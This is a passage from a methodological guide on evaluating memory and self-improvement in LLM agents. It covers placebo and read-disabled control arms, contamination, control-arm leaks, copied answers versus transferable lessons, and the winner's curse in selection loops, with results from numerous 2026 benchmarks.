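This is always true as arithmetic, but Farmanfarmaian points out that T − P measures the value of relevant content only if the real text and the placebo differ in relevance alone. If irrelevant notes distract the agent more than relevant ones do, T − P overstates that value. When P − B is close to zero, the placebo probably did little harm, although a benefit and a harm could have cancelled out. When P − B is strongly negative, a large T − P may mostly reflect harm from the placebo.

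Leaving out the placebo causes the opposite problem. If T is above B, the gain may come from the layout, the implied instruction or the random disturbance that Yang and colleagues observed. If T is equal to B, the notes may still contain useful information, with the extra text cancelling out its benefit. İşcan's code-repair experiment can be read this way, since real test cases beat the placebo but only tied with plain retries. A developer could then shorten the notes or retrieve them less often, whereas notes with no useful information would need replacing.

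Sha and colleagues used the same three irrelevant skills as the placebo for every task, so their result could depend on quirks of those three. Drawing new irrelevant notes for each task would average out such quirks. Real notes from the wrong tasks are usually safer than invented facts because they are true of the tasks they came from, but they may still give the agent general advice.

A user deciding whether to turn on a memory mainly needs to know T − B, since nobody would deploy the placebo. Claiming that the agent benefits from what it has learned requires T to be higher than both B and P.

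## Switching off recall and checking that the switch works

An experimenter can leave the memory as it is and stop the agent from reading it, instead of changing what the agent reads with a placebo memory. But a switch labelled "memory off" may turn off more than recall, only part of it, or nothing at all.

### Writing without reading

A memory system writes notes, stores them and recalls them. Many experiments turn all three on or off together, but writing notes can affect an agent even if it never recalls them. An agent that must write a lesson at the end of each attempt may check its work more carefully, or it may run out of steps sooner.

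In a read-disabled arm, the agent writes and stores notes as usual, but the program never puts them before the model. Here are three arms with invented pass rates:

| Arm | Writes and stores notes | Recalls notes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory system | No | No | 50% |
| Read-disabled | Yes | No | 53% |
| Full memory | Yes | Yes | 57% |

Recall adds 4 points in this example, and the act of writing adds 3. An experimenter who ran only the top and bottom arms would credit all 7 points to remembered experience.

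The 4 points still include any effect of having more text in the prompt. Experimenters can control for this by swapping in mismatched notes at the moment of recall, so that everything before it stays the same. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) replaces the memory in video models at the point where the model reads it, leaving the query, the earlier memory and the model's weights unchanged. This tests whether the model depends on the memory's content and not just on having a memory system, which is what removing the system tests.

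The writing step also needs a safeguard, because a model that can see the later task while writing a note can write down the answer, and recall will then look very useful. Yang and colleagues prevented this by giving the model only the past page visit and finalizing all the memories before pairing any with questions.

### Clearing the ordinary context

An agent's conversation history also works as memory. If an agent does several tasks in one conversation, the model can read its earlier attempts even without a memory store. Comparing an agent that has both a store and this history with one that starts each task afresh would therefore attribute the effects of both to the store. The experimenter has to start a new session for every task so that past experience can reach the model only through the store.

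*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test personal assistants on 204 tasks, grouped into 26 sequences. In one sequence, an early session contains a note that a release freeze has moved from 14 June to 16 June. In a later session, the agent has to give the current freeze date without being told it again. The agent does the later tasks once with access to what it kept from earlier sessions and once without, using the same model, prompt, tools and grading both times.

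The researchers ran seven models in Hermes, an open-source agent program. Scores run from 0 to 1 and mostly reflect how well the agent completed the task. The table gives the smallest and largest gain from stored state among the seven models:

| What the later task requires | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Reusing a procedure with several steps | 0.03 | 0.19 |
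| Looking up a stored reference at the right moment | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Using a correction instead of the old information | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average of all four | 0.13 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.4 had the largest average gain, from 0.51 to 0.75. The change in score also depended on the agent program. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the model, Hermes and nanobot each gained 0.13, while Agent-Zero scored 0.08 lower with stored state than without it.

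These gains are good evidence that most of the agents can store information and use it in a later session. They are weaker evidence of how much memory would help in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require information from an earlier session. PAST-Bench resembles a positive control in this respect. Some prompts even forbid the agent from guessing if it can't find the saved information, which keeps the score low for an agent without it.

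The switch also cuts off everything the agent kept, including notes, skills, saved files and session histories, so the gain alone does not show which of them helped. Xue and colleagues therefore checked the logs for signs that each agent had saved and retrieved the right thing. Hermes scored 0.64 on this measure and nanobot 0.57, although their gains were equal. Three of the measure's five parts also depend on how well the agent did the tasks, so it is not independent evidence. The researchers call their on/off comparison "a strong design control rather than a causal proof".

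Switching off memory can also damage an agent that relies on it. When the researchers added a rule to Hermes that blocked certain answers until the agent had consulted its memory, the gain from stored state rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but only because the control score fell more than the score with stored state. The score with stored state fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and the score without it fell from about 0.53 to 0.38. In the control, the rule probably kept sending the agent to a memory it could not use. An arm that never had a memory system would show how much of a gain comes from this kind of damage.

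### Gain over a stateless version

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) count any state that carries over between tasks, including the ordinary conversation. Their benchmark has six domains, and the tasks within each domain share something the agent can discover. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

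The researchers run the same system on every task with and without history, and subtract the score without history from the score with it. Each task's difficulty affects both scores, whereas a score that rises over the sequence could just mean that later tasks are easier. They divide the average difference by the room for improvement, so a system that scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

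The best result was a normalized gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history and no memory store. Four systems used GPT-5.4 and had published error margins:

| What GPT-5.4 carried forward | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notes that Mem0 extracted and retrieved | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| A playbook that ACE updated after each task | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
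| A notepad that the model edited itself | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full conversation produced a larger gain than ACE or the notepad, but the same gain as Mem0. The table shows that leaving the conversation in place helped as much as the best of these stores, so evaluators need to clear the context before attributing a gain to a memory store.

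### Showing the notes some of the time

Recall can also be partly on. Medical researchers often test a drug at different doses, because a larger dose of a drug that works will usually have a larger effect, at least up to a point. *VRL-Bench* includes a similar experiment, separate from its comparison with memory-free retries.

The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, had up to six attempts at each of 134 simulated household tasks and up to five at each of 100 questions that require combining several facts. After every failure, a model wrote a reflection and the program stored it. Before each new attempt, the program decided at random whether to show the agent all its stored reflections or none of them. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the last attempt:

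| Chance of seeing the reflections | Household tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6% | 50% |
| 25% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 75% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 100% | 76.1% | 49% |

The questions show no dose-response pattern. On the household tasks, success rises steadily up to the 75% setting and then falls, but these differences could be due to chance. Success is 6.7 points higher at 75% than at 0%, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +15.7.

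Seeing reflections helped early on, which the final scores don't show. On the household tasks, the agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1% by its third attempt, compared with 67.2% for the agent that never saw them. The first agent solved no more tasks after that, and the second nearly caught up. When the researchers averaged success over all six attempts, the agent with a 75% chance of seeing its reflections beat the agent that never saw them by 7.1 points (0.9 to 13.3).

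The reflections clearly reached the agent and affected what it did. In the arms with a random draw, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed attempt at a household task 11% of the time when it saw its reflections and 38% when it did not. For the questions, the figures were 5% and 20%. A broken switch therefore doesn't explain the flat final scores. The agent did try different things when it saw its reflections, but most of those attempts failed too.

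The two ends of the scale come from separate runs with full memory and no memory, so the 0% arm is not strictly read-disabled. This probably matters little, because a separate model call wrote the reflections after each attempt.

### An experiment in which recall rarely had anything to return

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, studied a system in which several agents divide up a question and pass short findings to one another. The system stored its reasoning about each question in a database and could retrieve it later for similar questions. The control arm turned off both storage and recall. In each arm, the agents answered about 100 questions from each of eight datasets, which covered general knowledge, long documents and graduate-level multiple choice.

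Recall raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.1 to +4.6). It also increased the peak computer memory needed to hold the model's context by about 2%, with an interval that excludes zero. Recall was therefore adding text to prompts but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Son and colleagues then worked out when recall could have made a difference. They cleared the database before each arm, so the system could retrieve reasoning only from earlier questions in the same run, and only if those questions were similar enough. In six of the datasets, the search found such reasoning for 24% of the questions that the system answered and returned nothing for the rest.

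| Questions | Effect of turning recall on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight datasets | +1.5 points | −1.1 to +4.6 |
| Recall could not return anything | +0.9 points | −0.7 to +2.6 |
| Recall could return something | −1.2 points | −7.3 to +4.6 |

The overall effect can be larger than the other two because it includes two more datasets and counts failed runs as wrong answers, while the other rows exclude failed runs.

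The questions on which recall could not return anything are a built-in negative control, because memory cannot have affected their answers. As expected, the difference of +0.9 points (+0.009 on the paper's scale) is consistent with zero.

The test of whether recall helps when it has something to return used only 138 questions, most from one multiple-choice dataset. The interval rules out a gain of more than about 5 points but not a loss of 7. Some questions counted as having something similar to return only because they shared the same instructions. Without that shared text, the share of questions that qualify falls from 24% to 20%.

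Son and colleagues argue that many common benchmarks would give the same result. Each question comes with its own evidence and is unrelated to the others, so reasoning about one rarely helps with the next. Clearing the database between runs is necessary, but it also removes the only closely relevant material. They conclude that a memory gain on such a benchmark is "more likely an artifact than a finding". That conclusion is stronger than results from one system can support, since an agent could learn a general method from unrelated questions. But their argument is a good reason to test memory on related tasks, as PAST-Bench and Continual Learning Bench do.

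*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against a related mistake, which is to score the memory arm only on tasks with a relevant record and then compare the result with a memory-free score on a broader or harder set. Son and colleagues avoided this by comparing both arms on the same questions within each group.

### Four faults behind false gains

Son and colleagues reached their result only after correcting four faults in their earlier experiments. Three had made memory appear to help, and the fourth had made small differences look meaningful.

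One fault was that the system saved its reasoning but never read it back, so both arms of every earlier memory experiment had run without memory. A separate component, meant to reorder search results by relevance, had been failing and leaving them in their original order. Neither fault produced an obvious error. Son and colleagues now count how often each component runs, and the summary of every run must show a count above zero for any component the paper makes a claim about. They also send one question with memory on and one with it off, and check that recall happens only when it is on. Testing only the "off" setting is not enough, because a memory that was never connected would pass.

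Reruns could also retrieve their own old answers. The database had accumulated 48,915 pieces of stored reasoning about 2,856 questions, and in one run that the researchers checked, all 100 questions already had an entry. On one dataset, the score rose with each repeat in all six groups of runs with identical settings. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 1,728. Clearing the stored reasoning lowered the score on one dataset from 29.5% to 22.8%. This fault presumably affected different versions of the system from the previous fault, since stored answers can't raise a score if nothing reads them. An experimenter can detect contamination by searching the memory for any of the test questions before the run begins.

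The arms also differed in more than memory, because the original "off" switch changed where the program ran and where it got its evidence. On one multiple-choice dataset, memory appeared to add 37 points, but only one arm had a corrected version of the step that reads the letter of the model's answer. With the same step in both arms, the difference was 1 point. Son and colleagues recommend comparing the exact requests that the two arms send, which should differ in only one field.

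Comparing requests cannot reveal differences in timing. The memory arm ran before the control in all eight pairs, and 23 questions failed in the control arm compared with 7 in the memory arm. In a ninth dataset, which the researchers left out of the average because it overlapped with three others, an outage stopped 17 questions in the control arm from reaching the system. Counting those questions as wrong gave memory an apparent gain of 7.1 points, while leaving out failed questions gave a loss of 0.6 points. If the researchers had included this dataset, the interval for the overall effect would have just excluded zero, giving a statistically significant benefit that came entirely from the outage. Alternating which arm runs first would prevent much of this bias.

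The built-in negative control could not have detected the outage, because it left out failed questions. In their study of web-page memories, Yang and colleagues instead reran any call that returned an empty or incomplete answer, because scoring it as wrong would have made some memories look harmful.

The remaining fault was treating differences smaller than the noise as real. When Son and colleagues repeated the same configuration on two datasets, scores varied enough to give a 95% range of about 9 to 10 points either way. Every difference they had planned to report between their system and the baselines was smaller than that. They had estimated the uncertainty from the questions within a single run, which made it look half as large as it was. The remedy is to repeat whole runs and compare the difference between systems with the spread across runs. Much of this spread seems to have come from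 contamination, because the range shrank to about 1 point either way after the researchers began clearing the memory between runs.

A check for any of these faults can itself be broken. Yang and colleagues had safeguards to keep the writer from seeing the later task, and they tested each one by introducing the problem and requiring the check to detect it. The same approach works for a recall switch. An experimenter can plant an old answer in the memory, or reconnect recall in the control arm, and confirm that the checks detect the fault.

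### Leaks into the control arm

The control can also keep part of what it is supposed to lack. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a skill, but in the "skill-disabled" arm they left the skill installed and used the prompt to instruct the agent not to use it. They were studying how an outsider could reconstruct a hidden skill, and an outsider can't uninstall it. An experimenter who controls the agent should remove the skill entirely. Many agent programs list the names and descriptions of installed skills in the prompt before the model chooses one, so an instruction not to use a skill still leaves some information about it there.

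Tools can also give the control arm some of the benefit of a skill. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave agents investment tasks, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. The skills combined written instructions with solvers, small programs that do the calculations. Bek, Bok and Sun withheld both from the control arm, warning that access to the solvers would confound the measured effect of the skills. Excluding one model that failed every task, the average score was 0.366 without the skills and 0.528 with them.

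This prevents the leak but leaves it unclear whether the instructions or the solvers helped. Answering that would take four arms, as Bek and colleagues acknowledge, and they ran two of them:

| | Without solvers | With solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | 0.366 | Not tested |
| With instructions | Not tested | 0.528 |

Other results suggest that much of the gain came from the solvers. Agents that wrote their own instructions and had no solvers scored only 0.371. The skills also raised scores most in portfolio construction (by 0.278) and risk management (by 0.218), where the solvers do most of the calculation, and much less in the analysis of company accounts (by 0.054). But an agent's own instructions may be worse than an expert's, so these results aren't conclusive.

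Whether shared solvers count as a leak depends on the claim. To measure the whole package, the control must have no solvers. To measure the written instructions alone, both arms need the same solvers, because otherwise the measured effect of the instructions would include the solvers' calculations. The same applies to an agent's memory. If the claim is about everything the agent keeps, the control must lose its notes, saved files and session histories, but if the claim is about the notes alone, the control should lose only the notes.

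## Remembered answers and lessons that transfer

An experiment can show that recall raises an agent's score without showing what the agent recalled. In Wei and colleagues' quadratic-equation example, the stored solutions and the stored formula would both help the agent solve the same equation again. To find out which one helped, the experimenter has to vary the test tasks.

### A ladder of test tasks

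Suppose an agent has solved 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0 and stored a note about it. The experimenter can then test the agent on four kinds of task, each less like the original than the last. The table shows how much three explanations predict the agent's score will differ from that of an agent without the note. A general prompt effect is a change that any extra text would cause.

| Test task | Example | Copied answer | Transferable lesson | General prompt effect |
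|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical task | The same equation | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Variant with a changed answer | 2x² + 5x − 1 = 0 | No gain, or a loss if the agent reuses the old answer | Gain | Gain |
| New task that needs the same lesson | Work out when a thrown ball lands | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Unrelated task | Translate a paragraph | No gain | No gain | Gain |

Real memories often combine copied answers, transferable lessons and a general prompt effect. For example, a memory might add 20 points on identical tasks, 7 on new tasks that need the same lesson and 2 on unrelated tasks. If the effects are additive and every kind of task leaves the same room for improvement, the general prompt effect accounts for 2 of the 20 points, the lesson for 5 and copying for 13. Each kind of task needs its own memory-free arm because the kinds may differ in difficulty.

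Benchmarks can supply tasks for the third rung. For example, *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) arranges 128 phone tasks into 64 pairs. The two tasks in each pair use similar apps and need similar skills but have different requirements.

The unrelated task is a control outcome, like deaths before the flu season in the vaccine studies. A note about quadratics can't help with translation, so a gain in translation must come from something else, such as the longer prompt or an unintended difference between the arms. That cause has probably raised the scores on the other rungs too. A loss on unrelated tasks is also informative. For agents that store experience in their weights, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking that performance on these tasks does not fall.

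Truly unrelated tasks can be hard to find. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that mainly advice about how to work carries over between different types of coding task. In one case, a note from a set of programming problems suggested testing code with a short inline script, and an agent used that advice to fix a bug in a real project. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) reports that memories built on one benchmark raised accuracy on every other benchmark in its selected tests. The comparison was with no memory at all, so the gain could come from real transfer or from a general effect of adding text to the prompt. Running the same tasks with a placebo memory would help separate the two, because irrelevant text should produce the prompt effect without teaching the agent a useful habit.

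### When the stored answer no longer fits

*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on tasks identical to those in its memory and on variants of them. The agent searched for items in a simulated warehouse, and its memory came from expert demonstrations of the same 100 tasks. Two of the memory designs kept the expert's actions and camera images. Agents with these memories succeeded 95.3% and 100% of the time when they started where the expert had. Their success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points when they started somewhere else, with the items in the same places.

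Another design kept a written summary of where things were, and its success rate barely changed between the two starting points. But an agent with no past experience did 7.1 points better from the new start, so the summary's advantage over that agent shrank by 5.8 points. Without that agent as a control, the summary would have seemed equally helpful from both starts.

The researchers then gave the agents four demonstrations per task and blocked a passage used in at least one demonstration, which made part of the stored route wrong. The agent without past experience kept only 44.8% of its earlier success, which suggests that the blocked routes were hard even without misleading memories. The agent with the summary kept 39.3%, while the agents with the two memories that recorded actions kept 56% to 58%. The agent with the summary had done best with a new starting point but did worst with a blocked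 route, so testing one kind of variant is not enough to show whether a memory transfers.

### Tips tested on old and new tasks

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent's own lessons on both old and new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as shopping and email. GPT-4.1 read transcripts of earlier attempts and wrote tips, such as checking that a payment method exists before checking out. The agent's prompt for each task then included five selected tips.

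The tips came from AppWorld's training and development tasks. This table gives the share of tasks completed, and the last column divides each gain by the failure rate without tips:

| Tasks | Without tips | With tips | Gain | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (source of tips) | 86.7% | 91.1% | +4.4 points | 33% |
| Development (source of tips) | 77.2% | 89.5% | +12.3 points | 54% |
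| New (held out) | 69.6% | 73.2% | +3.6 points | 12% |

The agent solved 4 more of the 90 training tasks, 7 more of the 57 development tasks and 6 more of the 168 new tasks. The gains on training and new tasks are similar in percentage points, but the agent had far more failures to fix on the new tasks.

AppWorld also groups tasks into scenarios, usually of three variants, and counts a scenario as complete only if the agent completes every variant. On this stricter measure, the gain was 14.3 points on new tasks, 10.0 on training tasks and 26.3 on development tasks. The gain was larger on new tasks than on training tasks, but the new tasks again had more room for improvement. The tips reduced the number of failed scenarios by 29% on new tasks, 38% on training tasks and 50% on development tasks.

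Both copied answers and real lessons would produce larger gains on the source tasks than on new ones. Real lessons would do so because every source task could produce a tip about its own difficulties, while some new tasks may need a lesson that no tip contains. Variants of the source tasks with changed answers would help separate the two explanations.

The gain on new tasks is harder to explain by copying, but the study had no placebo tips, so the gain could be a general prompt effect. It could also be luck, since other ways of writing and selecting the tips changed the completion rate on the same new tasks by between −2.9 and +4.2 points.

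### Skills written without experience

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 professional tasks, such as analysing flood risk or company filings. Human contributors supplied curated skills, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the solution to a particular task. In another condition, a model wrote its own skills, and a fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with them. The researchers ran this condition on three combinations of model and agent program:

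| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

The models that wrote the skills were instructed to read the task and inspect the files without solving it, so they were predicting what would help. These results therefore don't show whether agents can write useful lessons from experience.

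The scores may not measure the quality of the self-written skills. Li and colleagues examined transcripts from cases with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the skills. If those transcripts are typical, bad advice in the skills can't have lowered the scores, and something else must have differed between the conditions. In the Claude Code runs, writing and solving shared one trial, and on one task the writing used up the trial before the solver produced anything.

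The clearest success for a self-written skill came from copying. The model wrote the skill while looking at the actual task, and the skill listed the faulty parts of a web app and every identifier that the tests would check. Claude Code passed that task every time with this skill and never with the curated one, but the skill would probably be of little use on a variant with different faults.

The curated skills are better evidence that written procedures can help, because each had to cover a class of problems. Their gains probably overstate the benefit on ordinary work, since reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. A test of learning from experience would require the agent to attempt a task before writing the skill, then use the skill on variants of that task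 and on new tasks.

### Correct solutions that become bad lessons

An agent can draw bad lessons from good experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The puzzles were based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the correct solutions one at a time, and it rewrote its stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles.

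On identical tasks, copying answers and applying a useful lesson should both raise the score, or at least not lower it. The solutions did not cause the drop, because a memory written from all of them in one pass kept the score at 100%. Extra length doesn't explain the drop either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

The fall from 100% to 54% probably overstates the harm, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. The average score was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point fall is still large, and it is a better estimate of the harm.

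Repeated rewriting can remove the detail that makes a lesson usable. Zhang's web page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, follows a lesson for puzzles in which the solver recolours the largest object. The first version mentions maximum size. After 50 rounds of rewriting, the lesson refers only to the maximum of an unnamed numeric attribute.

In another experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family. Its performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations, as expected if the model was copying earlier answers. A researcher who tested only the repeats would have missed the problem.

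Newer models that managed their own memory had mixed results. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, compared with 78% without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18%, compared with 28%. GLM 5.2 matched its memory-free score of 22%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48%, compared with 40% without memory. All four had scored higher earlier in the run.

The paper also suggests giving the agent the raw records as a useful control for any method that distils experience into lessons. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with raw records and 43.2% with lessons that it had to keep rewriting. In that experiment, the agent benefited from keeping its experience but lost much of the benefit by summarizing it.

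### Lessons applied in the wrong place

A lesson that transfers to the right tasks can also interfere with others. Suppose an agent learns to fill in both an outbound and a return date when it books a round trip. The lesson should help with other round trips, but an agent that applies it to a one-way flight will make a mistake. Testing for this kind of error requires tasks that look similar to the original but where the lesson doesn't apply.

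Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, call these boundary cases. They tested lessons on four groups of tasks: the original task with minor changes, new tasks that needed the same behaviour, boundary cases, and tasks that the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the new tasks but did harm on the boundary cases. Broad lessons without clear conditions did more harm than specific ones. The researchers repaired some of these broad lessons by stating when they applied.

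The system tests each proposed lesson before storing it permanently. In one run, it accepted 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved performance on their intended tasks, because they did too much damage elsewhere. A system that checked only for gains would have stored all 205. The 101 rejected for this harm failed 22.8% of the tests designed to expose misuse, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. The system used the same tests to decide which lessons to reject, so the gap would probably be smaller on fresh tasks.

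Overall scores can hide much of this harm. When the researchers removed the misuse tests from their system, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, but success on a set of web tasks fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well lessons about a particular mistake transfer. Agents were given a recording of an episode that contained the mistake, such as walking back and forth between two locations. Each agent then took over an episode just before the same kind of mistake had occurred, so every test gave it a chance to repeat the error. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on text adventure games after one recorded episode. The memory columns show averages over six methods.

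| Where the recorded mistake came from | Game score, no memory | Game score, with memory | Mistake avoided, no memory | Mistake avoided, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same episode | 23.2 | 25.5 | 23.3% | 33.4% |
| Another episode of the same subtask | 21.2 | 24.0 | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| A different subtask | 23.9 | 20.9 | 26.7% | 34.7% |

When the mistake came from a different subtask, all six methods scored below the agent without memory, even though most of them avoided the mistake more often. Huang, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to notes that were too specific. In one detective game, an agent's note listed the rooms to enter, in order. A more general note advised examining any object that a character hands over.

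With one recorded episode, all six methods scored below the memory-free agent. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because all six were compared with the same memory-free score. If that score was high by luck, all six would look worse. With ten recorded episodes, four of the six scored above the memory-free agent.

The quality of a lesson also seems to matter. Across all six environments, agents avoided mistakes in single actions 48.5% of the time when the model could correctly detect, locate and diagnose the original error, and 37.3% when it could not. This is only a correlation, and errors that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

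Transfer also varies with the kind of work. *EvoMemBench* (2026) found steadier gains across tool-use tasks than across simulated household tasks, where the effect was more often neutral or negative. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents carried notes through a series of research tasks on energy systems. On the four tasks that could have benefited, two of the models, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, did almost no better with the notes than with no memory.

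### Whether copying counts as improvement

Copying is useful when real tasks recur. A help desk gets the same requests repeatedly, and a coding agent may encounter the same broken configuration every week. Recognizing the task and reusing a checked solution saves money and avoids new mistakes. Fang and colleagues therefore treat their results on source tasks as a measure of self-improvement on recurring work.

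A lookup table could return stored answers, but nobody would say it had become more capable. An agent can likewise raise its score on a fixed benchmark by storing more of the answers, without getting better at anything else. This can happen by accident, as when a rerun retrieves answers stored in an earlier run. Stored answers also go out of date, and an agent that copies them may not notice.

It seems reasonable to count copying as an improvement in the service an agent provides, but not as evidence that its wider ability has grown. Its practical value depends on how often tasks repeat. If a share r of future tasks are repeats, the average gain is

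r × (gain on repeats) + (1 − r) × (gain on new tasks).

Fang and colleagues reported gains of 12.3 points on development tasks and 3.6 on new ones. At those rates, an agent would gain about 8 points overall if half its tasks were repeats. Suppose another memory raises scores by 30 points on repeated tasks but lowers them by 2 on new ones. It would raise the agent's average score if more than about 6% of its tasks were repeats. A benchmark consisting only of repeats would show the 30-point gain but miss the loss on new tasks.

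## Luck, selection and task order

Even a gain on new tasks may be luck. An agent's score varies from run to run, and many self-improvement processes make this problem worse by keeping whichever version scores highest. Usually, a model repeatedly proposes changes to the agent's notes, prompt or code, and a program scores each changed agent on a set of tasks and keeps the change if the score beats the best so far. The version that survives may well be good, but it was probably also lucky, so its score overstates how well it will do next time, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

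### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues worked out what such a loop would report if none of its proposals helped. Suppose the loop scores the starting version and then N proposals that are exactly as good. Each score is the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and have the same distribution, with standard deviation σ.

After i proposals, the loop has i + 1 scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest. Proposal i therefore has a 1/(i + 1) chance of setting a new record and being accepted. Adding these chances gives the expected number of accepted changes:

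1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This is the sum of 1/i from i = 2 to N + 1. It comes to 2.9 for 25 useless proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

The reported gain is the highest of the N + 1 scores minus the starting score. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain is σ × mₙ, where n = N + 1 and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 99 proposals, m₁₀₀ is 2.51, so the expected gain is 2.51σ.

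Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. After 99 useless proposals, the loop will have accepted about four of them and will report a gain of about 12.5 points, from 50% to 62.5%. On fresh tasks, the final version will still score 50% on average. The false gain would be about 16 points with 1,000 proposals, and about 6 points with 99 proposals and 400 tasks.

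A chart of the best score so far would also look like learning. The chance of being accepted is one in two for the first proposal and one in a hundred for the last, so the curve rises quickly and then flattens.

Real systems show signs of the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system that automates research on training models. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and in 19 cases the original score was higher than the average of the later ones. If selection had no effect, this would happen in about half of cases. The winner's curse could also plausibly produce Hu and Tang's overstatements of 13 to 20 points, because a score on only 16 tasks can have a standard deviation of up to 12.5 points. But selected gains are often partly real. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, 9 of 11 skills chosen on one set of tasks also raised scores on a separate test.

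### Shared test tasks

The calculation assumes independent errors, but in a real loop every version usually attempts the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise, and this shared error cancels out when the loop compares them. Only the part of the error that differs between versions can affect the comparison.

For example, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of passing each of half the 100 tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of the others. It still passes 50% on average, but the standard deviation of repeated scores on these tasks is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points. The false gain from 99 useless proposals falls from 12.5 points to about 7.5. Apart from ties, the expected number of accepted changes stays near 4.2 because it depends only on how the scores rank. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, every score is the same and the loop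 accepts no changes.

Reusing tasks can also cause overfitting, which the calculation leaves out. A model that reads the failures on particular tasks can write changes that help only on those tasks. The resulting gain will appear again in repeat tests on the same tasks, but not in tests on new ones.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, measured both effects in loops that revise a memory system for long conversations. They ran each loop four times from the same starting version. The table shows the average gains for three of the loops on one benchmark:

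| Loop | What it revises | Gain on the questions used for selection | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | The settings of the memory system | +8.2 | +9.5 |
| MemPro | The memory program | +16.2 | +3.8 |
| GEPA | The prompts | +5.7 | +0.2 |

EvolveMem's gains carried over fully, while MemPro kept less than a quarter of its gain and GEPA kept almost none. GEPA's held-out gain was positive in some runs and negative in others.

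Luck in scoring explains only a small part of MemPro's shortfall. When Fang and colleagues re-evaluated MemPro's selected version without changing it, the variation implied a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for a single score. If each of MemPro's ten rounds produced one new version, choosing the best of 11 equally good versions would add about 2.6 points by chance. The gap between the two gains was 12.4 points, and most of it probably came from changes that suited the selection questions.

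### Running the null loop

A researcher can directly measure the false gain from selection by running the loop with proposals that cannot help, such as identical copies of the starting version. This null loop needs the same tasks, number of proposals and acceptance rule as the real one.

Subtracting that gain from the real loop's result may overcorrect, because a proposal that is much better than the others can win without much luck. The null loop also can't detect overfitting to the selection tasks, since its proposals are identical copies. On the rough figures above, a null version of MemPro's loop would have shown a gain of 2.6 points and would not have detected the other 10.

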